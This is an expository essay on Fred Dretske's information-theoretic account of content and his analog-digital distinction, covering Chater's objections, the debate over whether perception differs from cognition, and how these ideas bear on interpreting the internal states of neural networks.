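# Dretske's analog-digital distinction and the most specific content of a signal, with its application to neural networks

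## What does it mean for one state to carry information about another?

Informational theories of content are attempts in the philosophy of mind to explain how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, can be about something else. They start from the ordinary way that tracks in the snow carry information about the animals that passed, and a fuel gauge carries information about the fuel in the tank, whether or not anybody looks. *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), by the American philosopher Fred Dretske, bases an account of knowledge, perception and belief on this relation, using ideas from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication from the 1940s. The difficulty is that a state that carries one piece of information nearly always carries many others, whereas a belief or a statement has one content. Dretske responded by distinguishing two forms in which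 a state can carry a piece of information, analog and digital, and by looking for content in the most specific piece. The same difficulty has since arisen in work on artificial neural networks, where researchers try to work out what a trained network's internal states are about.

Information in this sense does not depend on interpreters. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, called it "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". If information is to explain minds, its definition cannot presuppose them.

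### Sources and bits

Shannon's theory measures amounts of information. It begins with a source, which Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, a doctoral thesis on Dretske's account, defines as a set of possibilities, each with a probability, of which exactly one must hold. Three fair coins make a source with eight possibilities. When the first coin lands heads, four remain; the second coin leaves two and the third leaves one. Each toss should count for the same amount, so the theory uses the factor by which a toss reduces the possibilities, which is always two, rather than the number it eliminates, which falls from four to two to one. Because factors multiply and information from independent events should add, the theory takes the base-2 logarithm of the factor. Each halving therefore gives one bit, the three coins give three bits, and the throw of a die, which reduces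 six possibilities to one, gives log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

When the possibilities are not equally likely, a state with probability p generates log₂(1/p) bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten generates 0.15 bits when it lands heads and 3.3 bits when it lands tails. The average is 0.47 bits a toss, less than half the 1 bit a fair coin generates, because the result is more predictable.

None of this settles *what* information a signal carries. In an example from Dretske's book, eight employees must choose one of themselves for an unpleasant job and send the manager a note with that person's name. They agree to write "Herman" if they choose either Herman or Shirley, whose health is delicate. A note that reads "Herman" therefore cuts eight possibilities to two, which makes 2 bits. The message that the choice fell on Herman or Shirley measures 2 bits, and so does the message that it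 fell on Herman or Donald. If the employees picked Herman, both messages are true, but the manager can learn only the first from the note.

### Dretske's definition

To separate such messages Dretske turned from average amounts to the single signal and the single condition. Let *s* be some item at the source, *F* a property, *r* the signal, and *k* whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Then *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

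P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left if and only if the probability that some fuel is left, given the reading, is 1. Given the manager's note, the probability of "Herman or Shirley" is 1 and that of "Herman or Donald" is only 0.5, so the definition correctly implies that the note carries the first message and not the second.

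Dretske illustrates the role of *k*, what the receiver already knows, with a peanut under one of four shells. One person has turned over shells 1 and 2 and found nothing. A second person arrives, unaware of this, and the two of them turn over shell 3, which is also empty. The newcomer goes from four equally likely locations to three, a gain of log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The first person goes from two locations to one, a gain of 1 bit, and learns that the peanut is under shell 4. The empty shell carries that information only relative to what the first person already knew.

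The requirement that the probability be less than 1 given *k* alone excludes what the receiver already knew from the information a signal carries. Chater imagines someone who watched through the keyhole as the peanut went under shell 4. For this person, the probability that the peanut is there is 1 whatever happens next. Without the requirement, any event, including the lifting of shell 1, would carry the information that the peanut is under shell 4.

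Chater nonetheless thinks that *k* does not belong in the definition. He points out that Dretske, in working out the peanut case, gives the two people different lists of possibilities, one with two places and one with four, and applies the same rule to both. Chater calls such a list of possible states, together with their probabilities, an idealisation, and holds that a signal carries information only relative to an idealisation. Dretske regarded the relativity to *k* as a minor concession to the way people talk, and thought it left information objective. The two treatments give the same answers in cases as simple as the peanut.

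Dretske requires the probability to be 1, not merely high, because with a lower threshold a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that *s* is *F* and the information that *s* is *G*, each with probability 0.91, but not the information that *s* is both, because the joint probability may be lower than 0.9. A lower threshold would also break what Dretske calls the Xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B holds, and B's holding carries the information that A holds, then C carries the information that A holds. Small uncertainties at each link can add up until the end of the chain carries no information about the start. Dretske calculates these probabilities with certain background conditions held fixed (the spring of a voltmeter keeps its stiffness, the observer is not hallucinating),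 since otherwise hardly any instrument would carry information about anything.

On this definition, a state can carry the information that *s* is *F* only if *s* is *F*, so false information is not a kind of information. A thermometer reading 72°F carries the information that its own room is at 72°F. It carries no information about another room that happens to be at the same temperature, because it would give the same reading if that room were colder. The probability in the definition therefore has to rest on some lawful dependence between the two conditions, rather than on coincidence.

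### Nesting

One piece of information is nested in another when the second carries the first. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and a parallelogram, that it is not a circle, and that it is either a square or a circle. These all follow from the figure being a square because of the meanings of the words, and Dretske calls such nesting analytic.

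Other nesting rests on laws of nature, and Dretske calls it "nomic". Water contains oxygen atoms as a matter of natural law, so any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. A person can still recognise water without ever having heard of oxygen. Nomic nesting can also link different objects. When a doorbell sounds, the sound carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button. By the Xerox principle, the sound therefore carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so information about the button is nested in information about the bell. This nesting depends on the wiring. If a short circuit were a real possibility, the probability that someone is at the button would drop below 1, and the sound would carry information about the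 bell but none about the button.

A regularity that holds only by chance does not create nesting. If all the spheres in a collection are plastic only because nobody happened to add a wooden one, a state that depends on a thing's being spherical need not depend on its being plastic. It can then carry the information that the thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. What the receiver already knows, however, can create nesting. "The peanut is under shell 4" is nested in "shell 3 is empty" for the person who had already looked under shells 1 and 2, but not for the newcomer.

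### Many pieces of information, one meaning

A signal therefore has no single informational content. Dretske accepted this as correct for information, but it distinguishes information from meaning. When Herman states that he will not come to a party, his words mean that he will not come. His making the statement may also carry the information that he dislikes the host and that he can speak English, but neither is part of what the words mean. Chater's example shows a further difference, which is that meaning can be false and information cannot. Somebody who says "The earth is at the centre of the universe" expresses exactly one proposition, which is false. The utterance cannot carry the information that the earth is at the centre, because it is not, but it may well carry information about the speaker's mood, sex or country of origin.

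Beliefs are like sentences in this respect, which makes nesting a problem for a theory of mind built on information. Dretske's example is a child learning what water is. Her teachers show her samples, and some structure in her head comes to respond to them. Every signal from the samples carries both the information that they are water and the information that they contain oxygen atoms. Neither the amount of information nor the definition of carrying, which treats both pieces alike, can explain why the structure should count as her concept of water and not of oxygen. To single out one piece of information, Dretske starts from the idea that a signal carries a piece of information in digital form when it carries nothing more specific about the same object, and in analog form when it does.

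### Nesting as sets of possibilities

"More specific" has a simple picture behind it. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, a chapter of the book that an anthology later reprinted, considers a vehicle with 100 possible speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, all equally likely. Each piece of information about the speed leaves some of the 100 possibilities open and removes the others. With the speedometer needle at 43, these are some of the pieces it carries:

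| Information about the speed | Possibilities left | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| It is 43 mph | 1 | 6.64 |
| It is between 40 and 49 mph | 10 | 3.32 |
| It is between 25 and 49 mph | 25 | 2 |
| It is below 50 mph | 50 | 1 |

Every set in the table lies inside the set on the line below it. More specific information leaves a smaller set, and a less specific piece of information is nested in a more specific one when the smaller set lies wholly within the larger.

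Dretske's definition can be stated in terms of sets, at least when the list of possibilities is finite and each has a nonzero probability. Let K be the set of possibilities that the receiver's knowledge leaves open, and R the part of K that remains once the signal has arrived. The signal carries the information that *s* is *F* when R lies inside the set of possibilities in which *s* is *F*, provided that K did not already lie inside that set. Because of this proviso, the table has no line for "it is below 100 mph", which was never in doubt for this vehicle. In these terms, the Xerox principle is the fact that if one set lies inside a second, and the second inside a third, the first lies inside the third.

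The sets need not all be nested, as the table might suggest. The number 43 is odd, so the needle also carries the information that the speed is an odd number of miles per hour. The set of odd speeds overlaps with the set of speeds between 25 and 49, but neither contains the other. If every set of speeds that includes 43 counts as a piece of information, except the full set of one hundred, the needle carries 2⁹⁹ − 1 pieces of information. Only the set containing 43 alone lies inside all the others.

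According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap identified the content of a sentence with the set of possible worlds it rules out, rather than the set it allows, so a more specific sentence has a larger content. Either way, much depends on which possibilities are counted. Laws of nature exclude some, such as water without oxygen, but accidental facts do not. A wooden sphere must still count as possible even though the collection contains none, because otherwise "plastic" would be nested in "spherical".

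The picture also doesn't distinguish between pieces of information that leave the same set of possibilities. For example, a coin lands heads exactly when the Queen's head faces up. Chater says that two such propositions track each other, meaning that each carries the information that the other holds. They are identical as sets, even though they are worded differently.

### Layers, activations and features

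An artificial neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, with one number for each of its units, or neurons. This new list is the layer's activation for that input. A feature is a property of the input that something in the activation responds to, such as a curve in a picture or positive sentiment in a sentence. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes the common view that each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activations, with a number for how strongly it is present. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use the word for single neurons, directions, elements of a dictionary that an auxiliary network has learned from the activations, and nodes of a circuit. *Mechanistic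 Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects that people use "feature" both for a component inside the network and for the property of the input that the component represents. Dretske's question requires separating the two, because the component is the signal and the property is part of what the signal may carry information about.

People have a practical reason for asking what an activation is about. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and tests of behaviour alone may miss deception. Their survey describes 2014 work which found that the early layers of an image network detected edges and that deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Such findings assign contents to internal states, and these assignments need a principle to justify them. One candidate principle appeals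 to information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a condition on which what a state represents depends on what it carries information about, and cites Dretske's book for theories of this type.

Taken alone, though, the condition allows a signal to carry too many pieces of information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses a notion of representation on which any internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. On this notion, such a cell plausibly represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small element of texture, all at once. Dretske's standard is stricter and would rule out some of these candidates. A shadow can produce the same bright and dark patches as the boundary of an object, so if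 shadows are among the possibilities, the cell does not carry the information that there is a boundary. But a cell that carried the information that there is a vertical edge at a certain place would also carry the information that there is an edge there, and that the image is not uniform.

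## What is the difference between analog and digital encoding in Dretske's sense?

Dretske drew the distinction in chapter 6 of his 1981 book to mark the different ways a signal carries two pieces of information when one is nested in the other. For example, a cell that carries the information that there is a vertical edge at some place also carries the information that there is an edge there, which is nested in the first. A signal that carries the information that *s* is *F* does so in digital form exactly when all the information it carries about *s* is nested in *s*'s being *F*. If it carries any further information about *s*, it carries the information that *s* is *F* in analog form. So if the cell carries nothing more specific about that place than "vertical edge", it carries "vertical edge" in digital form and "edge" in analog form.

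Analog and digital are therefore forms that a piece of information takes in a signal, not kinds of signal. The most specific piece of information about *s* is the only one in digital form, and all the others are in analog form. The restriction to one object, *s*, matters, and Chater disputes whether it can be made to work. Dretske concludes that every signal carries information in both forms. Strictly, this holds only if the list of possibilities has at least three members. If the list for a coin contains only heads and tails, a cry of "Heads!" carries just one piece of information about the coin, in digital form. It carries nothing less specific, because "heads or tails" was never in doubt.

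A signal that carries the information that *s* is *F* leaves open only possibilities in which *s* is *F*. It carries this information in digital form if it leaves all of those possibilities open, and in analog form if it rules some of them out. When each possibility at the source produces exactly one signal, a signal carries the information that *s* is *F* if it occurs only when *s* is *F*, and carries it in digital form if it also occurs whenever *s* is *F*.

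### Pictures and statements

Dretske first illustrates the distinction with a cup of coffee. Someone who says "The cup has coffee in it" conveys that there is some coffee in the cup, but nothing more specific about the cup or the coffee, such as how much coffee there is, how dark it is, or what size and shape the cup is. The statement therefore carries, in digital form, the information that the cup has coffee in it. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and the shape, size and colour of the cup.

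A picture can carry some facts only in analog form. A speaker can state that two things differ in size without saying which is larger, but a picture of them has to show one as larger. A speaker can also state that a yellow ball lies between a red one and a blue one without saying which of those two is on the left. Three balls in a row have six possible orders. If all six are equally likely, the statement rules out all but two and carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A picture rules out all but one and carries log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, which is one bit more because it also shows which side the blue ball is on.

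A picture must also carry one piece of information in digital form, namely the most specific piece it carries about the scene. Expressing it would take an enormously complex sentence that described every detail. People describing a photograph nearly always report information that it carries in analog form.

The signal, however, need not be complex. Dretske imagines a buzzer that sounds when and only when the scene is exactly as the picture shows it, though the scene may vary in ways the picture carries no information about. The buzzer would carry exactly the same information as the picture, and both would carry all of it in digital form. A single sound can carry in digital form what would take pages to write out, so the distinction does not depend on whether a signal looks like what it is about.

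Chater doubts that the coffee example shows a difference between pictures and statements. He argues that people habitually describe the two at different levels of detail. An utterance described by its sound carries information about the speaker's mood, health and nationality. It carries less when described as a sentence of English, and less still when described only by the proposition it expresses. Photographs can also be described in more or less detail. If someone sorts them only by whether they show a cup with coffee or a cup without, then a photograph in the first pile carries only the information that the cup has coffee in it, and carries it in digital form.

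Chater illustrates the dependence with Bill, a truthful poisoner whose voice falters when he has put poison in the cup. Bill says, falteringly, "Yes, the cup has coffee in it." If the list of signals distinguishes only "yes" from "no", the utterance carries the information "coffee" in digital form. The same is true if the list of signals includes the tone of voice but the list for the cup contains only "coffee" and "no coffee", because the faltering then corresponds to no listed difference in the cup. Only when the first list includes the tone of voice and the second includes the poison does the utterance carry the more specific information that the cup holds poisoned coffee, and it then carries "coffee" in analog form. The result would be the same if Bill answered with a photograph that was blurred whenever his hands shook.

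This seems right, and it limits what the coffee example can show. But it does not undermine the definition, which gives a definite answer once the two lists are fixed.

### The speedometer and the four tones

Both lists are fixed from the start in Dretske's main example, the vehicle with 100 equally likely speeds. Its speedometer pointer carries about 6.64 bits and is connected to a converter. The converter sounds one of four tones of increasing pitch to tell a novice driver which of four gears to use.

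The amount of information in a tone depends on how many of the 100 speeds would have produced it. The last column below gives the difference between that amount and the pointer's 6.64 bits.

| Tone | Speeds (mph) | Number of speeds | Bits the tone carries | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0–14 | 15 | 2.74 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 15–24 | 10 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 25–49 | 25 | 2 | 4.64 |
| 4 (highest) | 50–99 | 50 | 1 | 5.64 |

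The second tone carries most because it has the narrowest range. To find the average, each amount is multiplied by the probability of its tone:

0.15 × 2.74 + 0.10 × 3.32 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.50 × 1 ≈ 1.74 bits.

On average, the converter passes on 1.74 of the 6.64 bits and drops about 4.9. Four equally likely tones would average 2 bits, but the highest tone sounds half the time and carries only 1 bit.

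Suppose now that the vehicle is going at 43 mph. The pointer carries the information that the speed is 43 mph in digital form, because it carries nothing more specific about the speed. It also carries the information that the speed is between 25 and 49 mph, since 43 lies in that range. It carries this in analog form, because it also rules out the 24 other speeds in the range.

At 43 mph the converter sounds the third tone, which occurs when and only when the speed is between 25 and 49 mph. The tone therefore carries in digital form the information that the speed is in this range, which the pointer carried in analog form. The tone also carries information in analog form, such as that the speed is below 50 mph. But the conversion loses the information that the speed is 43 mph, since 32 mph would have produced the same tone.

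This is what Dretske means by converting a piece of information from analog to digital form, or digitalisation. The conversion loses information by definition, because a structure that carries a piece of information in analog form also carries something more specific, which a structure carrying the same piece in digital form does not. The more specific information is missing from the output but can remain in the input, as it does when the pointer still stands at 43 while the tone sounds.

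Dretske also calls the pointer as a whole an "analog representation" of the speed. He explains that this looser use is relative to the information the system is designed to communicate. The converter acts on the range, which the pointer carries in analog form. If someone designed a system to report the exact speed, the same pointer would count as digital in this sense.

### Why classification requires loss

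To classify things is to treat different things as the same in some respect. A converter that sounded a different tone for each of the 100 speeds would carry all 6.64 bits, but it would not put any two speeds into one class. Once two speeds share a tone, the tone no longer carries the information about which of them it was. Dretske therefore regards the loss of information as necessary for classification. Each of the four tones groups together speeds that require the same gear.

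Dretske's example from computing contrasts two ways of recognising letters. A template-matching program stores a pattern, compares it with the input, and attaches a label if the match is exact. From the label for a letter A, the receiver can learn that the input was an A of one particular font, orientation and size, because nothing else would have matched. As with the buzzer and the picture, the information has changed its physical embodiment but none of it has been lost, and Dretske denies that anything corresponding to classification has taken place. To recognise the letter A in many fonts and sizes, a program must produce one output for all of them by responding to something that each input pattern carries in analog form.

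Suppose a program's input can be any of 26 letters in any of 10 fonts and 20 sizes, for 5,200 equally likely patterns. A program with a separate template and label for every pattern outputs log₂ 5,200, or about 12.34 bits, the same amount it received. A program that outputs only the letter conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.70 bits. The missing 7.64 bits are the information about font and size, which the program must discard to give every A the same label.

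Losing information is not enough to make a classification useful, however. A converter could assign the 100 speeds to four tones at random, in groups of 15, 10, 25 and 50. It would lose exactly as many bits as Dretske's converter, but its tones would not help a driver. Dretske allows for this when he describes digital conversion as the removal of *irrelevant* information. The difference between 43 and 32 mph is irrelevant because of how gears work, which the number of bits does not reflect.

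### Continuous and discrete

Engineers and most philosophers use "analog" and "digital" in a different sense from Dretske's. In the usual sense, as Dretske describes it, a speedometer's pointer is analog because its position varies more or less continuously with speed. The oil-pressure light on a dashboard is digital because only two of its states matter, on and off. The same light would be analog if its brightness varied with the pressure. This usual distinction concerns ways of encoding a whole magnitude, such as speed or temperature. Dretske wanted a distinction for single facts about a particular thing, such as the fact that the temperature is over 100°, or that it is exactly 153°.

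Dretske's distinction is independent of the distinction between discrete and continuous representations. A photograph stored in a computer file is discrete, since it is a string of ones and zeros. But if it shows a cup of coffee, it carries in analog form the information that the cup has coffee in it, because it also carries information about how much coffee there is. The column of a mercury thermometer varies continuously with the temperature, but when it stands at 25°, it carries in digital form the information that the temperature is 25°, provided that it carries nothing more specific about the temperature. The activations of a neural network are lists of finely graded numbers, but this alone does not determine which pieces of information they carry in digital form.

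The ordinary distinction can be drawn in ways other than by continuity, and philosophers have disputed how to draw it since Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968). Epp (1993), in *The Analog/Digital Distinction in the Philosophy of Mind*, sets out Goodman's two main requirements for a digital scheme. No mark may belong to two types, and it must be possible, at least in theory, to determine which type a mark belongs to. Epp explains that small errors then do not build up as a signal passes from stage to stage, because a value such as 6.38 always counts as a 6. For Goodman, an analog scheme is dense, meaning that between any two marks there could be a third.

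David Lewis, in *Analog and Digital* (1971), replied with cases that are analog but not dense. Some analog computers receive their numbers as settings of a resistor, with 137 ohms standing for 137. The resistor could be a wire with a sliding contact, so that its resistance varies continuously, or a switch that adds 1-ohm resistors one at a time, so that it varies in steps. Lewis holds that the computer is analog either way. He proposes that analog representation uses a physical magnitude that is basic in physics, or nearly so, such as resistance or mass, even if it varies in steps. Digital representation uses the many combinations of a few magnitudes, each with few values. Thirty-six voltages, each positive or negative, can stand for 2³⁶ numbers, nearly 69 billion, and the wheels of an odometer work the same way, with ten values each.

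John Haugeland (1981) instead based the distinction on how well people or machines can write and read the signs. According to *On representing information*, he counts a device as digital if the procedures for writing and reading its signs give unambiguous results and always succeed under proper conditions, and as analog if it allows only approximate results. Corey Maley (2011) went back to Lewis's cases and defined analog representation by covariation, meaning that the sign increases or decreases along with the quantity it represents, in steps or smoothly. He defined digital representation as representing a number by a series of digits in some base. *On representing information* objects that this excludes codes that need not involve numbers, such as a list that assigns a state to each of three colours.

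Vincent Müller, in *Representation in Digital Systems* (2008), comes closer to Dretske. He holds that a digital representation registers whether an input is of a certain type, and so categorises it, much as Dretske's third tone does. But he concludes that a digital representation is just a discrete one. In a railway station, for example, the same electrical signal can move a clock hand one step or advance a displayed number by one. Both follow the flow of time equally well and both are discrete, so Müller counts both as digital. He also thinks that words can only approximate what a picture shows, whereas for Dretske a sufficiently complex sentence could express all the information the picture carries.

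A clock whose minute hand jumps between 60 positions separates these views:

| Account | What makes a representation digital | The jumping minute hand |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman | Types that are separate and that a reader can tell apart, with no density | Neither analog nor digital, if time is dense |
| Lewis | Combinations of a few magnitudes with few values | Analog |
| Haugeland | Writing and reading that succeed without error | Digital |
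| Maley | A series of digits in a base | Analog |
| Müller | Discreteness, in a state whose function is to represent a type | Digital |
| Dretske | Nothing more specific about the same object | Digital for the exact minute, analog for "past the half-hour" |

Dretske's account classifies the hand as both analog and digital, for different pieces of information. Every other account classifies a way of representing, so it gives the hand at most one of these labels. Dretske's account also doesn't depend on features that the others require, such as density, freedom from error, or resemblance between the sign and what it represents.

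### Are the labels misleading?

Chater calls Dretske's choice of terms "suggestive" but "misleadingly so". Dretske drew his distinction within the theory of information, and Chater thinks it is important, but it corresponds to none of the seven older versions of the analog-digital distinction that Chater surveys. Chater notes that the usual distinction could naturally have been extended to single facts by labelling each fact according to the device that carries it. A thermometer reading of 25° would then carry that fact in analog form simply because thermometers are analog devices, and a thermostat would carry the fact that the room is above 20° in digital form because it is a digital device. The two would not differ in how they carry information.

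*On representing information* finds it unclear whether Dretske meant to redefine the ordinary distinction or to introduce another, but he wrote that he was extending the old terms to "what is basically a different distinction". The paper also takes him to hold that a signal is analog when it carries more specific information than the system's aims require. This would make an ordinary clock face a puzzle, since it is a standard example of an analog device but does not obviously carry more information than anyone needs. However, that is the looser sense in which Dretske called the whole pointer analog, and his definition does not mention aims. The clock example does show how far his usage departs from the common one, because on his definition the clock carries its most exact reading in digital form.

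Dretske admitted that his usage was slightly unorthodox and said that the discussion would go on to justify it. The justification is mainly a comparison with analog-to-digital conversion. He had observed that the hands of a clock carry the time in analog form and that an alarm clock converts a preselected part of this information into digital form. The alarm is discrete, as the ordinary distinction requires, but it also drops everything about the time except that the set hour has come. The speedometer and its tones follow the same pattern. Dretske's distinction and the ordinary one coincide in these devices because each device turns a continuous input into a few discrete outputs and loses the more specific information. The two distinctions give different results when a device changes the medium but keeps all the information, like the buzzer that sounds for exactly one scene, or when both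 the input and the output are already discrete, like the program that reads scanned letters.

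## Does the analog-digital difference separate perceiving from thinking?

Dretske first applied the distinction to the difference between sensory experience and thought. On his account, seeing and hearing deliver information in analog form, embedded in more specific information about the same thing. Recognising, believing and knowing begin when the system converts a piece of that information to digital form. He thought many psychologists of the time were confused in treating sensation, perception, memory and thought as stages of one continuous process, with recognition and classification going on throughout.

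In his 1983 summary of the book, Dretske uses a duck to illustrate the difference. Someone who looks at a duck has an experience that carries the information that it is a duck, along with information about its size, colour and posture. This is enough for her to see a duck. She sees *that* it is a duck only if a further state carries this information in digital form, without the details about size, colour and posture.

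The thesis concerns how states carry information, so it does not require pictures in the head. A state can carry information in analog form without resembling anything, as a speedometer's pointer does. Experience can also leave out some of the information that reaches the eye, such as information about colour at the edge of vision. But a sensory state must make its information available to something that can convert it to digital form. Dretske therefore holds that "a system that cannot know cannot see", although a creature that can know things can also see what it does not recognise.

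### Seeing more than one notices

Someone glances at a playground with 27 children. She sees them all but has no time to count, so she believes only that there are many, or more than a dozen. Dretske argues that her experience must have carried information about the exact number, because otherwise it would not be true that she saw 27 children rather than 26 or 28. Her experience is then related to her belief as the speedometer's pointer is to the tone.

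This argument is a little quick, because she can see 27 children without her experience carrying the information that there are exactly 27. Her experience only has to register each of the 27, and it then carries the information that there are at least 27. It carries the information that there are exactly 27 only if a twenty-eighth child would have changed it, and that child might have been hidden behind the others. Still, "at least 27" is more specific than anything she believes, which is enough for Dretske's purpose.

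Experiments that George Sperling published in 1960 give firmer evidence. As Dretske describes them, viewers saw nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds and could name only three or four, though they said the letters still seemed visible for a moment after the display had gone. The position of a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters vanished affected which letters the viewers could name. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) gives the figures for a display of 12 letters. Viewers could recall three or four letters from the whole display, but they could also recall three or four from any single row if that row was cued after the letters had gone. Since they could not know which row would be cued, roughly 3.5 letters must have been available from each of the three rows, or about 10.5 in all.

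Dretske concludes that the marker changes which information the viewer converts to digital form, and that the limit of three or four letters is a limit on conversion. The results support him on where the limit lies, but they do not show that the brain had classified nothing before the marker appeared, since some letters in the brief store might already have been recognised. A psychologist whom Dretske quotes in a note calls the store "precategorical", but she also says that separating true sensory storage from the effects of recognition is a central problem in this research.

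The same reasoning applies to older measurements of human capacity. Chater recalls 1951 experiments in which people judged a marker's position on a scale. Their judgments carried about 3.0 to 3.2 bits, equivalent to eight or nine equally likely positions, however many positions the marker could take. Dretske points out that such experiments measure the whole path from the senses to the answer, so they find only the capacity of the stage that can carry the least information. He cites the engineer J. R. Pierce, who observed that even if a person can get only 27 bits from a picture, nobody could make a satisfactory imitation of it with 27 bits.

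### Learning as a change of code

If recognition is conversion, then learning to recognise something need not involve taking in more information. Dretske imagines a child with keen eyesight who has not yet learned what daffodils are, and a nearsighted teacher who has. The child may receive more information from the flower than the teacher does, but only the teacher knows that it is a daffodil. A magnifying glass would not help the child, because the information she needs is already reaching her and she has to learn to extract it.

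The same issue arises for animals. Heinrich Klüver trained monkeys to respond to the larger of two rectangles, and they kept choosing the larger one when he changed the sizes. Dretske argues that if the rectangles had looked the same to the monkeys before training, no rewards could have taught them to treat the rectangles differently. He therefore finds it most natural to say that the monkeys' experience already contained the information about relative size, and that training taught them to extract it. He allows that training can sometimes change how things look, but sees no reason to think that it always does.

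In the task with three rectangles, the animals had to pick the one of intermediate size. Chimpanzees could learn this, but monkeys found it extremely difficult. Suppose the monkeys cannot learn it. They can still see that rectangle A is larger than B and that B is larger than C, and the information that B is intermediate is nested in those two facts together. On Dretske's account, the monkeys' experience carries this information, but they cannot form a belief with that content.

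Dretske holds that digitalisation is necessary for cognition but not sufficient. The speedometer with tones digitalises information about speed but neither sees nor knows anything. For one thing, it can't learn. Its pointer registers 32 mph, but the system can never learn to sound a separate tone for speeds between 30 and 35. Living things can change which information they digitalise, briefly when their attention shifts and more permanently when they acquire a concept.

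### Conversion at every stage

Chater argues that digitalisation cannot separate perceiving from thinking because it occurs throughout perception. Psychologists commonly hold that the purpose of vision is to produce descriptions that memory and reasoning can use, such as that there is a cat on the mat. Producing such a description is digitalisation. The intermediate stages of vision also classify. In David Marr's 1982 theory, early stages sort patterns of light into blobs and lines, and later ones describe surfaces and objects.

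Dretske might reply that he is separating thought from sensation, not from perception as psychologists understand it. Chater considers two meanings of "sensation". If it means the response of the sense organs, a light receptor in the eye plausibly carries information in digital form about the local intensity of light at certain wavelengths. If it means how things look and sound, which is what Dretske mainly has in mind, sensation results from a good deal of classification. A ring turned to different angles casts differently shaped images on the retina but still looks circular. A wall half in shadow looks the same colour all over. In both cases the visual system responds in the same way to different inputs, which is how Dretske himself describes classification.

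This is a serious objection to the idea that experience comes before all digitalisation. However, it does not follow that experience carries in digital form the information that the ring is circular. The ring also looks tilted and of a certain size, so the experience carries more specific information about it than that it is circular. The visual system has discarded information about the retinal image but kept more information about the ring than a belief about its shape needs.

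A harder case for Dretske comes from one of his own notes, where he quotes the psychologist Irvin Rock on figures that seem meaningless at first and look different once the viewer recognises them. Chater takes this to show that how things look depends on how the perceptual system has organised them. If so, recognition sometimes shapes the experience that, on Dretske's account, comes before it. Dretske treats such figures as special cases of perceptual learning, but they are at least exceptions to that order.

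Chater's most general argument does not depend on psychology. Nearly every signal carries some piece of information in digital form, so any process whose output carries less information about the source than its input did has converted some piece from analog to digital form. Even a thermometer carries the temperature in digital form, and no one believes that thermometers think. Chater concludes that a process can be called analog-to-analog or analog-to-digital only relative to a chosen piece of information. For example, the light-sensitive chemistry of the eye leaves the information that John is losing at chess in analog form, while later processes in an observer's brain may convert it to digital form.

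Chater considers limiting cognition to the digitalisation of information about properties that do not figure in physical laws, which would include being a tiger but exclude temperature and magnetism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly proposes sensitivity to properties outside physical laws as a test for mental representation. Chater does not try to refute the proposal, but he observes that the difference between the two kinds of property, rather than the analog-digital distinction, would then separate cognition from everything else.

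### Moving the line

Chater also applies his point about the cup of coffee to perception. Even for one piece of information, where conversion happens depends on the chosen lists of signals and of states at the source. He imagines an animal that can detect dogs and ferrets but not cats. Its retina has 100,000 points, each active or inactive, so it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. On this description, a retinal state produced by a scene containing a ferret carries in analog form the information that there is a ferret, because it also carries information about such things as the time of day and the length of the grass. The animal's ferret detector then converts the information to digital form.

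Suppose we group all the retinal states that trigger the ferret detector into one class and all the others into a second. Described this way, the retina has only two states, and one of them carries "there is a ferret" in digital form. The analog-to-digital conversion now happens in the eye instead of the brain. We get the same result if we keep the original description of the retina but describe the surroundings only by whether a ferret is there. On either description, the processes in the eye would count as cognitive and the later processing in the detector would not.

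Chater admits that these descriptions are "just crazy", but holds that the theory of information cannot exclude them. He compares them to strange ways of counting. A 314-page book can be counted as one thing, or as 315 things if one counts the pages and the cover. Arithmetic does not determine which count is appropriate, and this is not a defect in arithmetic. But the difference between sensing and thinking is not supposed to depend on how anyone chooses to describe things.

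Facts about the animal can rule out some of the descriptions. For example, the same retina also supplies the animal's dog detector. A retina with only the states "ferret" and "no ferret" would carry no information about dogs in scenes where ferrets and dogs come and go independently, so the coarse description cannot explain how the animal detects dogs. Dretske requires a sensory state to make information available for conversion, so the description should include the differences that later stages can use. This answers the ferret case fairly well, but it appeals to causes and uses as well as to information. Chater himself makes the related point that, on a strange enough description, the retina may already carry the information that a grandmother has arrived in digital form, but on any description it takes a brain to respond to her arrival.

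### The distance between experience and concept

Aydede and Güzeldere (2005), in *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*, develop Dretske's account by asking how much information each conversion loses, rather than looking for a single point of conversion. They accept that recognising an object involves classifying it, so they count perceptual recognition as a kind of conception, even when it is automatic and unconscious. On their account, the boundary falls between sensation and perception.

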